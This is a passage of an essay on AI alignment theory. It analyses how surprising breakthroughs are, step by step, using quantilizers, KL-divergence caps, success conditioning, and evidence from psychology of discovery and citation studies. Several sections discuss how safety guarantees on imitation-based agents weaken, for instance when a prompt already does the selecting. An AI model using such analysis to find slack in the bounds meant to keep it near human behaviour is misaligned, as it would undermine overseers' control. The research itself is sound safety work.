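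One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that language models as early as GPT-2 should have moved Soares towards the view that large collections of simple heuristics can together do human-level mental work. Another commenter, trying to give Soares's view, replied that GPT-2 lacked the dangerous habits mainly because it was bad at thinking.

Yudkowsky had argued about a related question in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less sure that alignment would be so hard, in an online discussion that Soares moderated. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without endangering everyone. Yudkowsky would not rule out that a shallow system could prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising a vast number of proof patterns and searching very deeply. But he denied that helping to solve alignment was much like producing a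 machine-checkable proof.

Ngo replied that evolution had done very little to adapt human brains for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but thought that people who did not know what the two abilities had in common would overestimate how far developers could push one without getting the other. When Ngo asked what they had in common, Yudkowsky said that he had not had much success explaining it to anyone.

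## Measuring surprise before the work starts or after each result

People who think ordinary steps can lead to a breakthrough usually point to how surprising each step is given the results so far, while people who doubt it point to how surprising the breakthrough seemed before the work started. A short calculation connects the two measures.

### The accounting identity

Let V be the chance that the work succeeds if it continues as the base distribution predicts, given everything that has happened so far. For the chemist with the odd residue, V is 1/80 at the start of the day. It rises to 1/40 when she notices the residue, to 1/4 when she has analysed it, and to 1 when she sees what it is good for. These steps increase V by factors of 2, 10 and 4, which multiply to 80.

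The same thing happens on every path that ends in success. If V₀ is the chance at the start, V₁ the chance after one step, and so on, the terms in the middle cancel:

V₁/V₀ × V₂/V₁ × … × Vₙ/Vₙ₋₁ = Vₙ/V₀ = 1/V₀

The last V is 1 because the work has succeeded by then. The gains in log₂ V therefore add up to −log₂ V₀ bits, which is the surprise measured before the work starts. For a one-in-a-trillion result, every successful path gains about 40 bits in total, and the paths differ only in how they divide those bits among the steps.

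V can also fall along the way. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated V at several points in a language model's answers to mathematics problems by having the model continue repeatedly from each point. At one point the model wrongly claimed that an equation had a single solution, and its chance of a correct answer dropped by 0.992, a loss of about 7 bits or more. Elsewhere a correct counting step raised the chance by 0.430, a gain of at least 0.8 bits. A solver who recovers from a bad step has to regain the lost bits, so the net total for a successful path stays the same.

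V is hard to estimate. Standard training for such models uses a separate network to estimate it, and Wang and colleagues found that this network predicted the direction of change in V correctly about 50% of the time early in training and 46% later. In a separate comparison, their own design reached about 53%, against 51% for the standard one. An agent that relied on estimates like these to recognise progress would do little better than guessing. Having the model continue repeatedly from each point gives a better estimate but takes much more computation.

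The identity also limits how much a likely step can raise V. V is always the average of its possible values after the next step, weighted by their probabilities. A step with a chance of 1/2 can therefore at most double V, and it does so only if every alternative would have led to failure. In general, a step can't gain more bits than its surprisal. A breakthrough can still be made of likely steps, but it needs many of them. If every step on a path had a chance of at least 1/4, the path needed at least twenty steps to gain 40 bits.

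### What selecting for success does to each step

Suppose someone collects many runs of the base distribution and keeps only the successful ones. Steps that helped will be more common in this collection than in the original. The chance of taking a particular step and then succeeding is P(step) × V(after the step), and the chance of succeeding at all is V(before the step). Dividing one by the other gives the step's chance among the successes:

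P(step | success) = P(step) × V(after) / V(before)

Each step's probability is therefore multiplied by the same ratio as in the identity. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this formula for language models whose output must obey a formal grammar. There, V is the chance that an unfinished text will end up valid.

Over a whole successful path the ratios multiply to 1/V₀, so the path becomes exactly 1/V₀ times as likely as before, and the probability of every failing path drops to zero. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) proves this for programs that search for proofs. A quantilizer with q = V₀ does the same if it gives every success a utility of 1 and every failure a utility of 0. When the agent chooses every step itself, as in writing a proof, its KL divergence from the base distribution is then −log₂ V₀, the full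 surprise measured before the work starts.

### What the agent chooses and what the world supplies

Some steps in an experiment are results that the experimenter doesn't choose. Suppose the chemist is as likely to run a certain test as to skip it. She gives a particular result a credence (a degree of belief) of 1/1,000. If it appears, she is as likely to follow it up as to dismiss it as contamination. She makes a discovery if and only if she follows it up.

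| Event | Chance | V afterwards | Bits gained | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1/4,000 | | |
| She runs the test | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1 | her |
| The result appears | 1/1,000 | 1/2 | 10 | the world |
| She follows it up | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | her |

The discovery has a surprisal of 12 bits before the work, and her choices account for only 2 of them.

The 1/1,000 probability behind the other 10 bits could reflect either luck or only how little she knew. If the result depends on a rare accident in the flask, it appears in about one test in a thousand. If it follows from a law of chemistry, it appears every time anyone runs the test, and she just didn't know the law. Suppose a thousand chemists like her work separately. With a rare accident, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of them makes the discovery. With a law that is either true or false, there is a 99.9% chance that none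 of them does and a 0.1% chance that about 250 of them do. The expected number of discoveries is one quarter in both cases, but a failed test is worth repeating only if the result depends on luck.

KL divergence between two agents includes only their choices. The probability of a whole history is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the world's probabilities for each result. Two agents in the same world share the world's probabilities, so these cancel when we divide one agent's product by the other's. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define the divergence using action probabilities alone. They take the largest value that any sequence of observations could produce, so a cap on it holds whatever the world is like. They describe this quantity as the evidence an observer would expect to gain about which agent was acting. The colour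 of a flask adds no such evidence, because the flask would have turned the same colour for either agent.

By this definition, an agent that always runs the test and always follows up the result diverges from the chemist by 2 bits. Judged from the start, it raises the chance of the discovery from 1/4,000 to 1/1,000. It makes the discovery whenever the law holds, and no agent can make it otherwise.

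This weakens the argument that an agent which reliably reaches a one-in-a-trillion result must be 40 bits away from human behaviour. The argument holds if one in a trillion is how often people would reach the result in the world as it is. If that figure partly reflects people's uncertainty about the world, the agent can be much closer to human behaviour. In a world where the law holds, people like the chemist make the discovery a quarter of the time, so an agent that always makes it need only be 2 bits away from them.

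Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns against confusing good choices with luck when training an agent on successful runs. Those runs reflect both, but an agent that copies the actions cannot reproduce the luck. In his example, a gambler picks at random between two machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The better machine produces 50.5% of the wins, so copying the winning plays raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Always choosing the better machine would raise it to 50.5%. A win under random choice has a surprisal of 1 bit, and choosing the better machine accounts for only 0.014 bits of it.

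As Russo notes, the distinction disappears in text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus one more token. If a language model writes an imaginary lab notebook, it writes the results as well as the experiments. Someone who picks the most successful notebook out of a thousand may have picked the one with the luckiest made-up result. The 10 bits of selection then apply to an invented result, and the real test will probably give a different one. The world supplies its share of the bits only if the agent stops to receive real results.

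### Which measure answers which question

A funder deciding whether to back the chemist should use the surprise measured before the work starts, which includes how unlikely the needed results are. A project with a 1 in 4,000 chance of success is a poor bet unless the prize is very large, even if each step will look reasonable when the chemist takes it.

Whether an imitator of people would make a particular choice depends on the surprisal of that choice given all the earlier results. The chemist would follow up the strange result half the time, even though almost nobody would have expected to face that decision.

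Safety depends on how far the agent departs from human behaviour over the whole project, measured by adding up the bits for its choices but not for the results. Suppose 30 of a breakthrough's 40 bits come from results and 10 from choices. An agent can then make the breakthrough whenever the facts allow it, without making any course of action more than about 1,000 times as likely as people would. The expected harm, judged from the start, is at most about 1,000 times that of the base distribution, instead of the trillion times that 40 bits would allow. Whether a limit on each step can keep the total this low is a separate question.

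A rare result can weaken the evidence that the base distribution is safe. Suppose people cause a disaster in one project in a million on average, but all of those disasters occur in the one project in a thousand where the rare result appears. The risk is then one in a million before the work starts and one in a thousand once the result has appeared. A laboratory that brings in the agent after seeing the result faces the higher risk, however good the average record is.

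### Defining the outcome and the step

These calculations need a definition of success that includes every outcome that would count as one. If the same discovery could be written up as any of 2⁹⁶⁰ different pages, each with a surprisal of 1,000 bits, the discovery itself has a surprisal of 40 bits. Russo does this by sorting all possible end states into successes and failures, so that V is the chance of reaching any success.

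One can also easily define the class of outcomes too narrowly, around whatever turned up. If a laboratory could find any of 1,000 equally useful compounds, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its chance of finding a useful one is about 1 in 1,000, or 10 bits of surprise. Someone who instead calculates the chance of the exact compound it found will get 20 bits, whichever compound it is.

The size of a step also needs to be chosen carefully. A 200-word research plan with a surprisal of 40 bits averages 0.2 bits a word, or a chance of about 87% for each word, but the whole plan is still far more surprising than a choice with a 50% chance, such as a chemist's decision to run a test. A sensible unit for comparing them is everything the agent does between one real result and the next. The agent gets no information from the world during that stretch, so everything it writes there counts as one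 choice.

### When the prompt does the selecting

A language model's next step can look ordinary because the prompt already contains the unlikely part. In a January 2021 note in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey argued that one can treat a model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer because it produces human-like text. But any guarantee is very weak, because q is the chance that a human would write the prompt, which is very low.

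A prompt limits the model to texts that begin with it. If these make up a fraction q of all the texts people might write, each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose a breakthrough takes forty steps, each at even odds, and a prompt describes the first thirty-nine. The last step adds only 1 bit of surprise, and a person might well take the same step. But the prompt has already selected for 39 bits, so a guarantee based on q would let the expected harm grow by a factor of about 550 billion.

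That is an upper limit, and a prompt can steer the model far less than q implies. For example, adding a random twelve-digit reference number makes the prompt a trillion times less likely but probably doesn't change what follows.

It also matters how the earlier results got into the prompt, because two prompts with the same wording might involve different amounts of selection. A user who runs one test and reports whatever happens hasn't selected anything, even if the result was a one-in-a-thousand surprise. The model then has to respond to what happened, as a person in the same laboratory would. But if the user runs a thousand projects and shows the model only the most promising one, the user has already done about 10 bits of selection.

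### Estimates made too early

Most arguments about breakthroughs use guessed probabilities, and the chance of a late step is hard to guess before the early ones have happened. *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, is a well-known example. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

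*Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to explain an error Yudkowsky had named. Forecasters should judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, but they find it hard to update enough on successes they have only imagined. People also overlook other routes to the goal and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. A long enough list of stages can then make almost any outcome look improbable, including outcomes that later happen.

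Silver's starting figure may still have been reasonable. Six stages at even odds give a chance of 1/64. If the chance was 75% after four stages, V had grown by a factor of 48, which implies a chance of about 38% at each of those four stages. Trump then had a 75% chance of getting through the last two. The product is still 1/64, but more of the surprise comes in the early stages, when forecasters learned from Trump's success that their picture of the race was wrong.

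Research can follow the same pattern. Suppose the chemist gives a theory a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If it is right, ten planned experiments will all succeed, and if it is wrong, each has an even chance of success. The first experiment therefore has a 55% chance of success. Using 55% for every experiment would put the chance that all ten succeed at about 1 in 400. The true chance is about 1 in 10, because each success makes the theory more credible and the next success more likely. After five successes, the sixth has an 89% chance.

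Yudkowsky went further and recommended against estimating in stages at all. He had criticised Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is really hard to take in a series of imagined successes as if one had seen them. But he thought that listing the steps usually helps, and noted that businesses successfully estimate sales from the share of customers who get through each stage of a purchase. Businesses can base those estimates on customer counts, which have no equivalent for a discovery that hasn't happened.

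### Estimates made too late

Someone who already knows the result tends to make the opposite mistake. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. He also told each of four other groups that a different outcome had really happened, so most of these students got false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

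English-speaking students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several classes. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

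Telling people to ignore what they knew barely helped. Another 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When 94 more tried to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Fischhoff also describes a study of people who made predictions before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked to recall their predictions weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher chances than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

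Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 study of 890 people that found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The team behind the 2021 study repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results they have already seen, which is closer to a discovery. They found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias probably exists, but the size of Fischhoff's original effect is less certain.

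Raising a probability after seeing a result is sometimes correct. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the chance of blue on a later draw should go up, because the urn now seems to contain more blue balls. But that blue draw still had a 50% chance given what anyone knew before it, so its surprisal is still 1 bit.

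Small errors of this kind add up over many steps. If hindsight doubles the odds of a step that had an even chance, the step will seem to have had a chance of 2/3. Forty such steps have a surprisal of 40 bits, but in hindsight they would seem to have only 23, so a one-in-a-trillion result would look like one in 11 million. A single 40-bit step with doubled odds would still seem to have 39 bits. Hindsight may therefore make a long series of modest steps look much easier than it was, but have little effect on how hard a single very improbable step looks. This assumes that an effect measured on short passages carries over to research, which Fischhoff did not test.

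Historians of a discovery know how it ended, and so do the scientists who made it when they write their memoirs. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that when the past seems unsurprising, people can be unprepared for the many surprises ahead. The best evidence of how likely a step was is a forecast someone recorded after seeing the earlier results but before seeing the next one.

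## Evidence from human discoveries: how likely was the next step?

Scientists seldom write down the odds of their next idea during a discovery. As a substitute, psychologists have given many people the data an earlier scientist had and counted how many took the next step.

### Rediscovering Kepler's law

In 1618 the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that the time a planet takes to go round the sun varies as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the planets' distances and orbital periods without saying what the numbers measured, and asked for a law that summarised them. Four students found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close.

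Four in 14 is 29%, or 1.8 bits of surprise. With so few students, the true chance could plausibly be from 8% to 58% (3.6 to 0.8 bits), but even 8% is far above one in a trillion.

The students thought aloud on tape. They mostly searched through possible mathematical functions, using rules of thumb similar to those in BACON, a discovery program that Simon had helped to write. If two quantities rise together, BACON divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. The table applies these rules to modern figures for four planets, with D as the planet's distance from the sun in multiples of Earth's distance and P as its period in years.

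| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Across the planets, distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P) rise together, so the first step is to divide D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply those two, which gives D²/P. That result rises as D/P falls, so the last step is to multiply D²/P by D/P, which gives D³/P². This value is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. Reaching a constant is as clear a sign of success as the click Simon's faulty safe makes when a dial is turned to its correct setting.

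Kepler's contemporaries took much longer. Strassler (2022), in *Why Didn’t Copernicus Figure Out Kepler’s Third Law Decades Earlier?*, points out that any schoolchild with a calculator can check the law using data from Copernicus, who published 75 years before Kepler found it. He attributes the delay partly to the fact that some of the mathematics we take for granted didn't exist yet, and a calculation we do in an instant could take an hour or a whole day. Another possible reason is that hardly anyone was looking for a formula linking those two columns, whereas the experimenters had asked the students to look for one.

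### A simulated genetics laboratory

The bacterium *E. coli* makes an enzyme to digest lactose only when lactose is present. The biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob explained how in 1961, and won a Nobel Prize for it four years later. Certain genes keep the enzyme-producing genes switched off until the bacterium needs the enzyme.

Dunbar (1989), in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, asked 20 undergraduates to work out on a computer how genes control an enzyme. They had taken one introductory biology course and knew nothing about gene regulation. He first taught them the methods with an example in which one gene switches others on. He then gave them up to 90 minutes to find the roles of three candidate genes, called I, P and O. I and O were inhibitors, and P did nothing.

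All 20 students started by looking for a gene that switched the enzyme on, and 18 of them began with the same three experiments, removing each gene in turn. If a gene had been switching the enzyme on, removing it would have stopped production. Instead, removing I or O produced a large amount of the enzyme, and removing P changed nothing. The students then did one of three things.

| Response to the unexpected results | Students | Found inhibition |
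|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreted the results to fit the original idea | 6 | 0 |
| Kept searching for an experiment that would confirm it | 7 | 0 |
| Set out to explain the unexpected results | 7 | 5 |

Five of the 20 students succeeded, which is 2 bits of surprise. By the chain rule, that rate is the product of 7/20, the chance that a student set out to explain the results, and 5/7, the chance of finding inhibition after that. The first factor accounts for 1.5 of the 2 bits. The students who succeeded took about as long as the others and ran about as many experiments, so the main difference was that they decided to pursue a different question. Soares worries about a larger version of this step, in which a researcher whose plan has failed has to reconsider what she is trying to find out.

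Dunbar tested this explanation with 20 more students from the same population. This time gene P did switch the enzyme on, so students could find the activator they were looking for, and 19 did. The full mechanism was now more complicated, but 14 students discovered that I and O were inhibitors, 11 of them after finding the activator. The success rate rose from 25% to 70%, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Dunbar concluded that the original goal had kept students from considering other explanations.

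The six students who reinterpreted their results concluded that P, the gene with no role, controlled the enzyme. Four of the available experiments disprove this, and all six students had run at least one of them. Wrong answers of this kind outnumbered right ones, six to five. This suggests a risk in relying on many sampled attempts. A model that imitated the whole group of students would find inhibition about a quarter of the time, but if it also imitated their judgement, it would often accept a wrong answer and stop.

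### How much the set-up changes the odds

In an experiment that Dunbar published in 1993, 4 of 20 students solved the same genetics problem. Schunn and Dunbar (1996), in *Priming, Analogy, and Awareness in Complex Reasoning*, used that figure as a baseline. The day before giving 80 students the genetics problem, they gave them a puzzle about why some viruses lie dormant. For two of the four groups, the answer was that an enzyme inhibits the virus. One of these groups had to discover this by experiment, and the experimenters told the other the answer.

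The next day, 41% of students in these two groups solved the genetics problem, compared with 21% in the groups whose virus puzzle had a different answer. Being told about inhibition helped as much as discovering it. None of the students who benefited mentioned the virus puzzle while working on the genetics problem, so the idea seems to have become easier to think of without their noticing. The evidence is not very strong, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (two-sided test), although the same groups also proposed inhibition significantly more often.

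The virus puzzle was also much easier. It allowed only 12 possible experiments, and in the group that had to discover inhibition, 14 of 20 students named it immediately after the experiment that pointed to it. Three others had suggested it earlier. So most students had the idea at once when the evidence was plain and nothing suggested the opposite. In the genetics problem, the practice example led students to expect the opposite, and Schunn and Dunbar kept that example partly to make the problem hard enough that some students would fail.

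The success rates therefore depend heavily on the experimenters' choices. About 20% of students found the idea in one set-up, while well over 70% of the same kind of students found it in another. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely Monod and Jacob were to find the mechanism, and Dunbar wrote that he was not trying to simulate how they did it.

### What the experimenters had already chosen

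In both replications, the experimenters did much of the scientist's work in advance. Qin and Simon's students knew to look for a law and were given only the relevant numbers. Dunbar's students had three suspect genes, a choice of 120 experiments, and a computer that ran each one immediately and tabulated the results. They didn't have to invent a technique or wonder whether a result came from contamination.

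The steps that led to the right question, data and methods may have been the unlikely ones. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, argue that scientists search for ways of representing their data and for new kinds of experiment, as well as for hypotheses and experiments. The replications leave out most of that search. By the chain rule, the chance of a discovery is the chance of arriving at the right question, data and methods, multiplied by the chance of then finding the answer. The laboratory studies measure only the second factor, which came to about 2 bits in each case, so the first could be 2 bits or 40.

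The choice of which discoveries to replicate is also biased. An experiment in which nobody succeeds is not very informative, so psychologists need a problem that some students can solve in an hour or two. They would never choose a discovery that depended on a one-in-a-million idea.

But a working scientist knows far more than an undergraduate with one biology course and can spend years on a problem, so she might well be more likely than the students to take the steps that the experiments do measure.

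### Discoveries made more than once

A step can also be unlikely for each person but likely for a field. If 20 people work separately and each has a 25% chance of finding inhibition, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7%. One way to study this is to look at discoveries that several people made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace).

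The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that "multiples", discoveries that more than one scientist makes independently, are the rule. *What's in a name?*, a history of an idea in biochemistry that scientists discovered twice, summarises the reasoning: once enough knowledge has accumulated, a discovery becomes inevitable, and more than one scientist is likely to make it.

The psychologist Dean Simonton built statistical models of multiples, which treat them as the result of many small chances. If a large number of people each have a small chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution:

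P(k people make it) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

Here μ is the expected number of independent discoverers over some period. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, so μ = 1. There is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The discovery has a surprisal of 10 bits for any one researcher, but only 0.7 bits for the field, which has a 63% chance of making it.

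Multiples can therefore be common even when discoveries are far from inevitable. In this model the ratio of pairs to triples is 3/μ, so if a record contained three times as many pairs as triples, μ would be about 1. Then 42% of the discoveries made would be multiples, and 37% of possible discoveries would remain unmade in the same period.

The record of discoveries leaves out those nobody has made, which makes likely steps look more typical than they are. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have μ = 2 and the other half have μ = 0.02. People would make 86% of the first half but only 2% of the second, so 98% of recorded discoveries would come from the first half. A historian could correctly conclude that nearly every known discovery had been likely for its field, even though half of all possible discoveries were unlikely to be made.

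Multiples are also hard to count. Once one scientist publishes, others usually stop working towards the same result, so multiples that would have happened go uncounted. But historians may also overcount, by treating two results as the same discovery when they differ in important ways, or treating people as independent when they had heard of each other's work. The number of known inventors can also change. *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* describes how Bell filed his patent for the telephone just before Elisha Gray, and how the story changed again when Antonio Meucci's "speaking telegraph" became known.

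Sometimes the second discovery of the same thing comes decades after the first. *What's in a name?* notes that accumulated knowledge doesn't explain these cases, and that Simonton attributed such "premature" discoveries to people with unusual abilities and backgrounds. Merton, quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, says that discoveries far apart by the calendar may still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time", depending on what each society knew. That is reasonable when two societies had no contact, but if any gap can count as simultaneous, multiple discoveries are no longer evidence that a step was likely at a particular date.

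Big successes are rare even for the best individuals. Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* (2021) cites a finding that high-impact ideas are a small part of even Nobel laureates' output, and that scientists who produce more work also tend to have more impact. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* describes the usual Poisson model of individual output, in which the chance of a success in a given period is a person's ability multiplied by a typically very small constant.

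A developer could run a thousand copies of an imitator to stand in for a field of a thousand researchers. But copies of one model may all overlook the same things, and somebody would still have to find the one good result among a thousand attempts.

### Predicting what scientists will try

Assuming that a thousand researchers have equal chances is a simplification. The average would also be 1 in 1,000 if two of them each had a 1/2 chance and the rest had none. A copy of a randomly chosen researcher would then still have a 1 in 1,000 chance (about 10 bits of surprise), but a copy of one of those two would have a 1/2 chance (1 bit). An imitator's chances therefore depend on whom it imitates, and on whether anyone can tell in advance who is likely to succeed.

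Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tried to predict discoveries from the connections between researchers and topics. Their program starts with a property, such as the ability to generate electricity from heat, and picks a random paper that mentions it. It then picks a random author or material from that paper, moves to another paper by that author or about that material, and repeats the process. Chemists who have worked with a material, and their collaborators, are more likely to think of testing it for a new property. Scientists should therefore soon test the materials that the program reaches often.

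The program predicted 50 materials for each property, using only papers published before a cut-off date. For three energy-related properties, it chose from about 100,000 candidate compounds using papers published before 2001. Its predictions came true about twice as often as those of an earlier program that used only the text of abstracts. The program also predicted which of about 4,000 approved drugs people would try against COVID-19. By the end of 2020, 38% of its predicted drugs had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% for the text-only program. By July 2021, the figures were 42% and 12%.

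A drug's entry into a trial shows that researchers thought it worth testing, not that it works, so the COVID-19 result is better evidence about human choices than about discovery. A 38% chance is 1.4 bits of surprise. The step is large because it covers anyone in the world starting a trial of a particular drug within a year. The 38% also covers only the program's 50 top-ranked drugs. Trials the program failed to predict don't lower it, so the average trial could have been much more surprising.

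Sourati and Evans also predicted who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 researchers the program ranked highest, 40% published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material within a year, and 20% published a new photovoltaic one. Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity, photovoltaic materials turn light into electricity, and ferroelectric materials have an electric polarisation that can be reversed. The percentages are averages over yearly predictions from 2001 to 2017. The target was broad because any new material with the property counted, as did every author on the paper. Even so, the results suggest that researchers' chances of making a discovery are very unequal, and that publication records reveal part of the difference.

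Modelling people accounted for only part of the improvement. When Sourati and Evans removed authors from the walks, leaving only materials and properties, their program still clearly beat the older, text-only program on the energy materials. They suspect that vague words in the abstracts had made the older program less accurate. Information about the researchers helped most on topics with few earlier papers.

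They also define discovery narrowly, as the first report that a known material has a known property, so the program can't predict a new concept or a new kind of experiment. Such discoveries may be among the easiest steps in science to foresee.

They then reversed the method to look for promising ideas that scientists were unlikely to have. The program favoured materials that seemed relevant to a property but had little connection to the people who studied it. As they strengthened this preference, fewer of the suggestions appeared in later papers, and those that did usually took longer to appear. But the suggestions' average scores on independent estimates of quality held up until the preference was much stronger. In the cases they studied, these scores rose above the average for published discoveries before collapsing.

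The estimates came from physical theory and data on how proteins interact, and nobody had confirmed most of the suggestions in a laboratory. If the estimates are roughly right, people are unlikely to reach some valuable results soon, even though each result only pairs a known material with a known property. An agent kept close to what scientists in the field normally do would tend to miss them too.

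### Why unlikely combinations have more impact

Evans and Feng Shi had similarly found that papers with unexpected combinations of keywords or cited journals are more likely to be among the 10% most cited (Shi and Evans, 2023, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*). An earlier draft, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019), gives detailed figures for nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents.

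Researchers built a model that gives a high probability to combinations of topics that tend to go together, and measured a paper's novelty by the surprisal of its combination, which is higher for less probable combinations. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be highly cited, and those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were about four times as likely. Papers at the top on both measures were about five times as likely, a nearly 50% chance. The most novel patents were only about twice as likely as average to be highly cited.

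The same model was good at predicting which combinations would appear the following year. Given a real biomedical paper's keywords and a random set, it scored the real set higher 98% of the time. Most random sets of keywords make no sense and are easy to reject, so this result doesn't show that science is almost entirely predictable. Among a million random combinations, about 20,000 would on average still score higher than the real one.

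Most research can be fairly predictable even if surprising papers have more impact, because the chance that scientists produce a given combination and the chance that a paper is highly cited once it exists are different conditional probabilities. Suppose the most surprising 1% of papers have a 50% chance of being highly cited. Since 10% of all papers are highly cited by definition, the surprising papers would make up only 5% of the highly cited ones, and less surprising work would make up the other 95%.

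The second probability also applies only to published papers, and many unlikely combinations presumably fail and are never published. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) cites earlier work that found that unfamiliar combinations of knowledge produce more variable results. A researcher who picks combinations because they are unlikely therefore probably has worse odds than the published papers suggest. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since they reflect attention as well as merit.

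A combination can also surprise a field but be obvious to the person who makes it. Among the measures of authors' backgrounds in the 2019 draft, the distance between their earlier work and the audience they were writing for best predicted high citation. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as average to be highly cited. Shi and Evans conclude that most of these breakthroughs happen when researchers from one field solve a problem in a distant one. The method may be routine for them, and coming across the problem is the rare event.

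Sourati and Evans describe a well-known case in which the information scientist Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of research. One linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to the thickness of the blood, and the other showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson suggested that fish oil might relieve the disorder, and later experiments supported him. The inference was easy for anyone who knew both facts, but hardly anyone was in a position to know both.

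Suppose one researcher in 10,000 knows both bodies of research, and half of those would make the connection. A researcher picked at random then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making it, or 14.3 bits of surprise. For a researcher who already knows both, the chance is 1 in 2, or 1 bit. A model shown the two sets of papers together would be in the same position as that researcher. But whoever picked those two sets out of thousands has already done some of the selecting, as with any prompt.

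In the 2019 draft, by contrast, Nobel Prize-winning papers had extremely surprising combinations of topics but a more ordinary mix of cited journals than average. *International Research Collaboration* describes a related hypothesis, that the papers with the greatest impact add a new combination to a large body of conventional knowledge. If so, the surprise in a breakthrough may be concentrated in one or two steps, with much more likely steps around them. The data can't settle this, because keywords describe the finished paper and don't record the steps that led to it.

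### Forecasting research with language models

Researchers have started to combine these maps of science with language models. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, researchers asked 100 research group leaders to evaluate ideas generated by such a system. They estimated an idea's impact by forecasting how many citations it would attract. They acknowledge that citations depend on the field and on social factors, and don't fully capture originality or practical value. A citation forecast also covers a whole idea at once, so it can't show how surprising each step would be.

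The project's map of science is also limited to concepts that already occur at least nine times in the literature, which it links in pairs. According to the report on the project, this favours established topics and may miss promising ones that are just emerging. The map also cannot represent a breakthrough that depends on a concept nobody has named yet.

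## Evidence from language models: how likely is the next step?

Counting how many students took a step gives only a rough estimate of its probability. Measuring probability is easier with a pretrained language model, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone who can run the model can calculate how likely each part of a text was, given everything before it.

### Reading step probabilities off a model

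To measure the surprisal of a step in a written research plan, researchers give the model the plan and add up the surprisals of the tokens in that step. They often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 1.5 is about 0.58 bits per token, so a 600-token answer with that perplexity has a surprisal of about 350 bits. That figure applies only to the answer's exact wording. To estimate how likely the model is to give a correct answer in any wording, the practical method is to have it answer many times and count how often it is correct.

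These probabilities are flawed estimates of what a person would do. They describe what people write down, and recent training data also include text generated by language models, so a newer model is partly predicting the output of other models. The probability of a step also depends on both the model and the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a pretrained model, describes tests in which longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on a set of mathematics problems.

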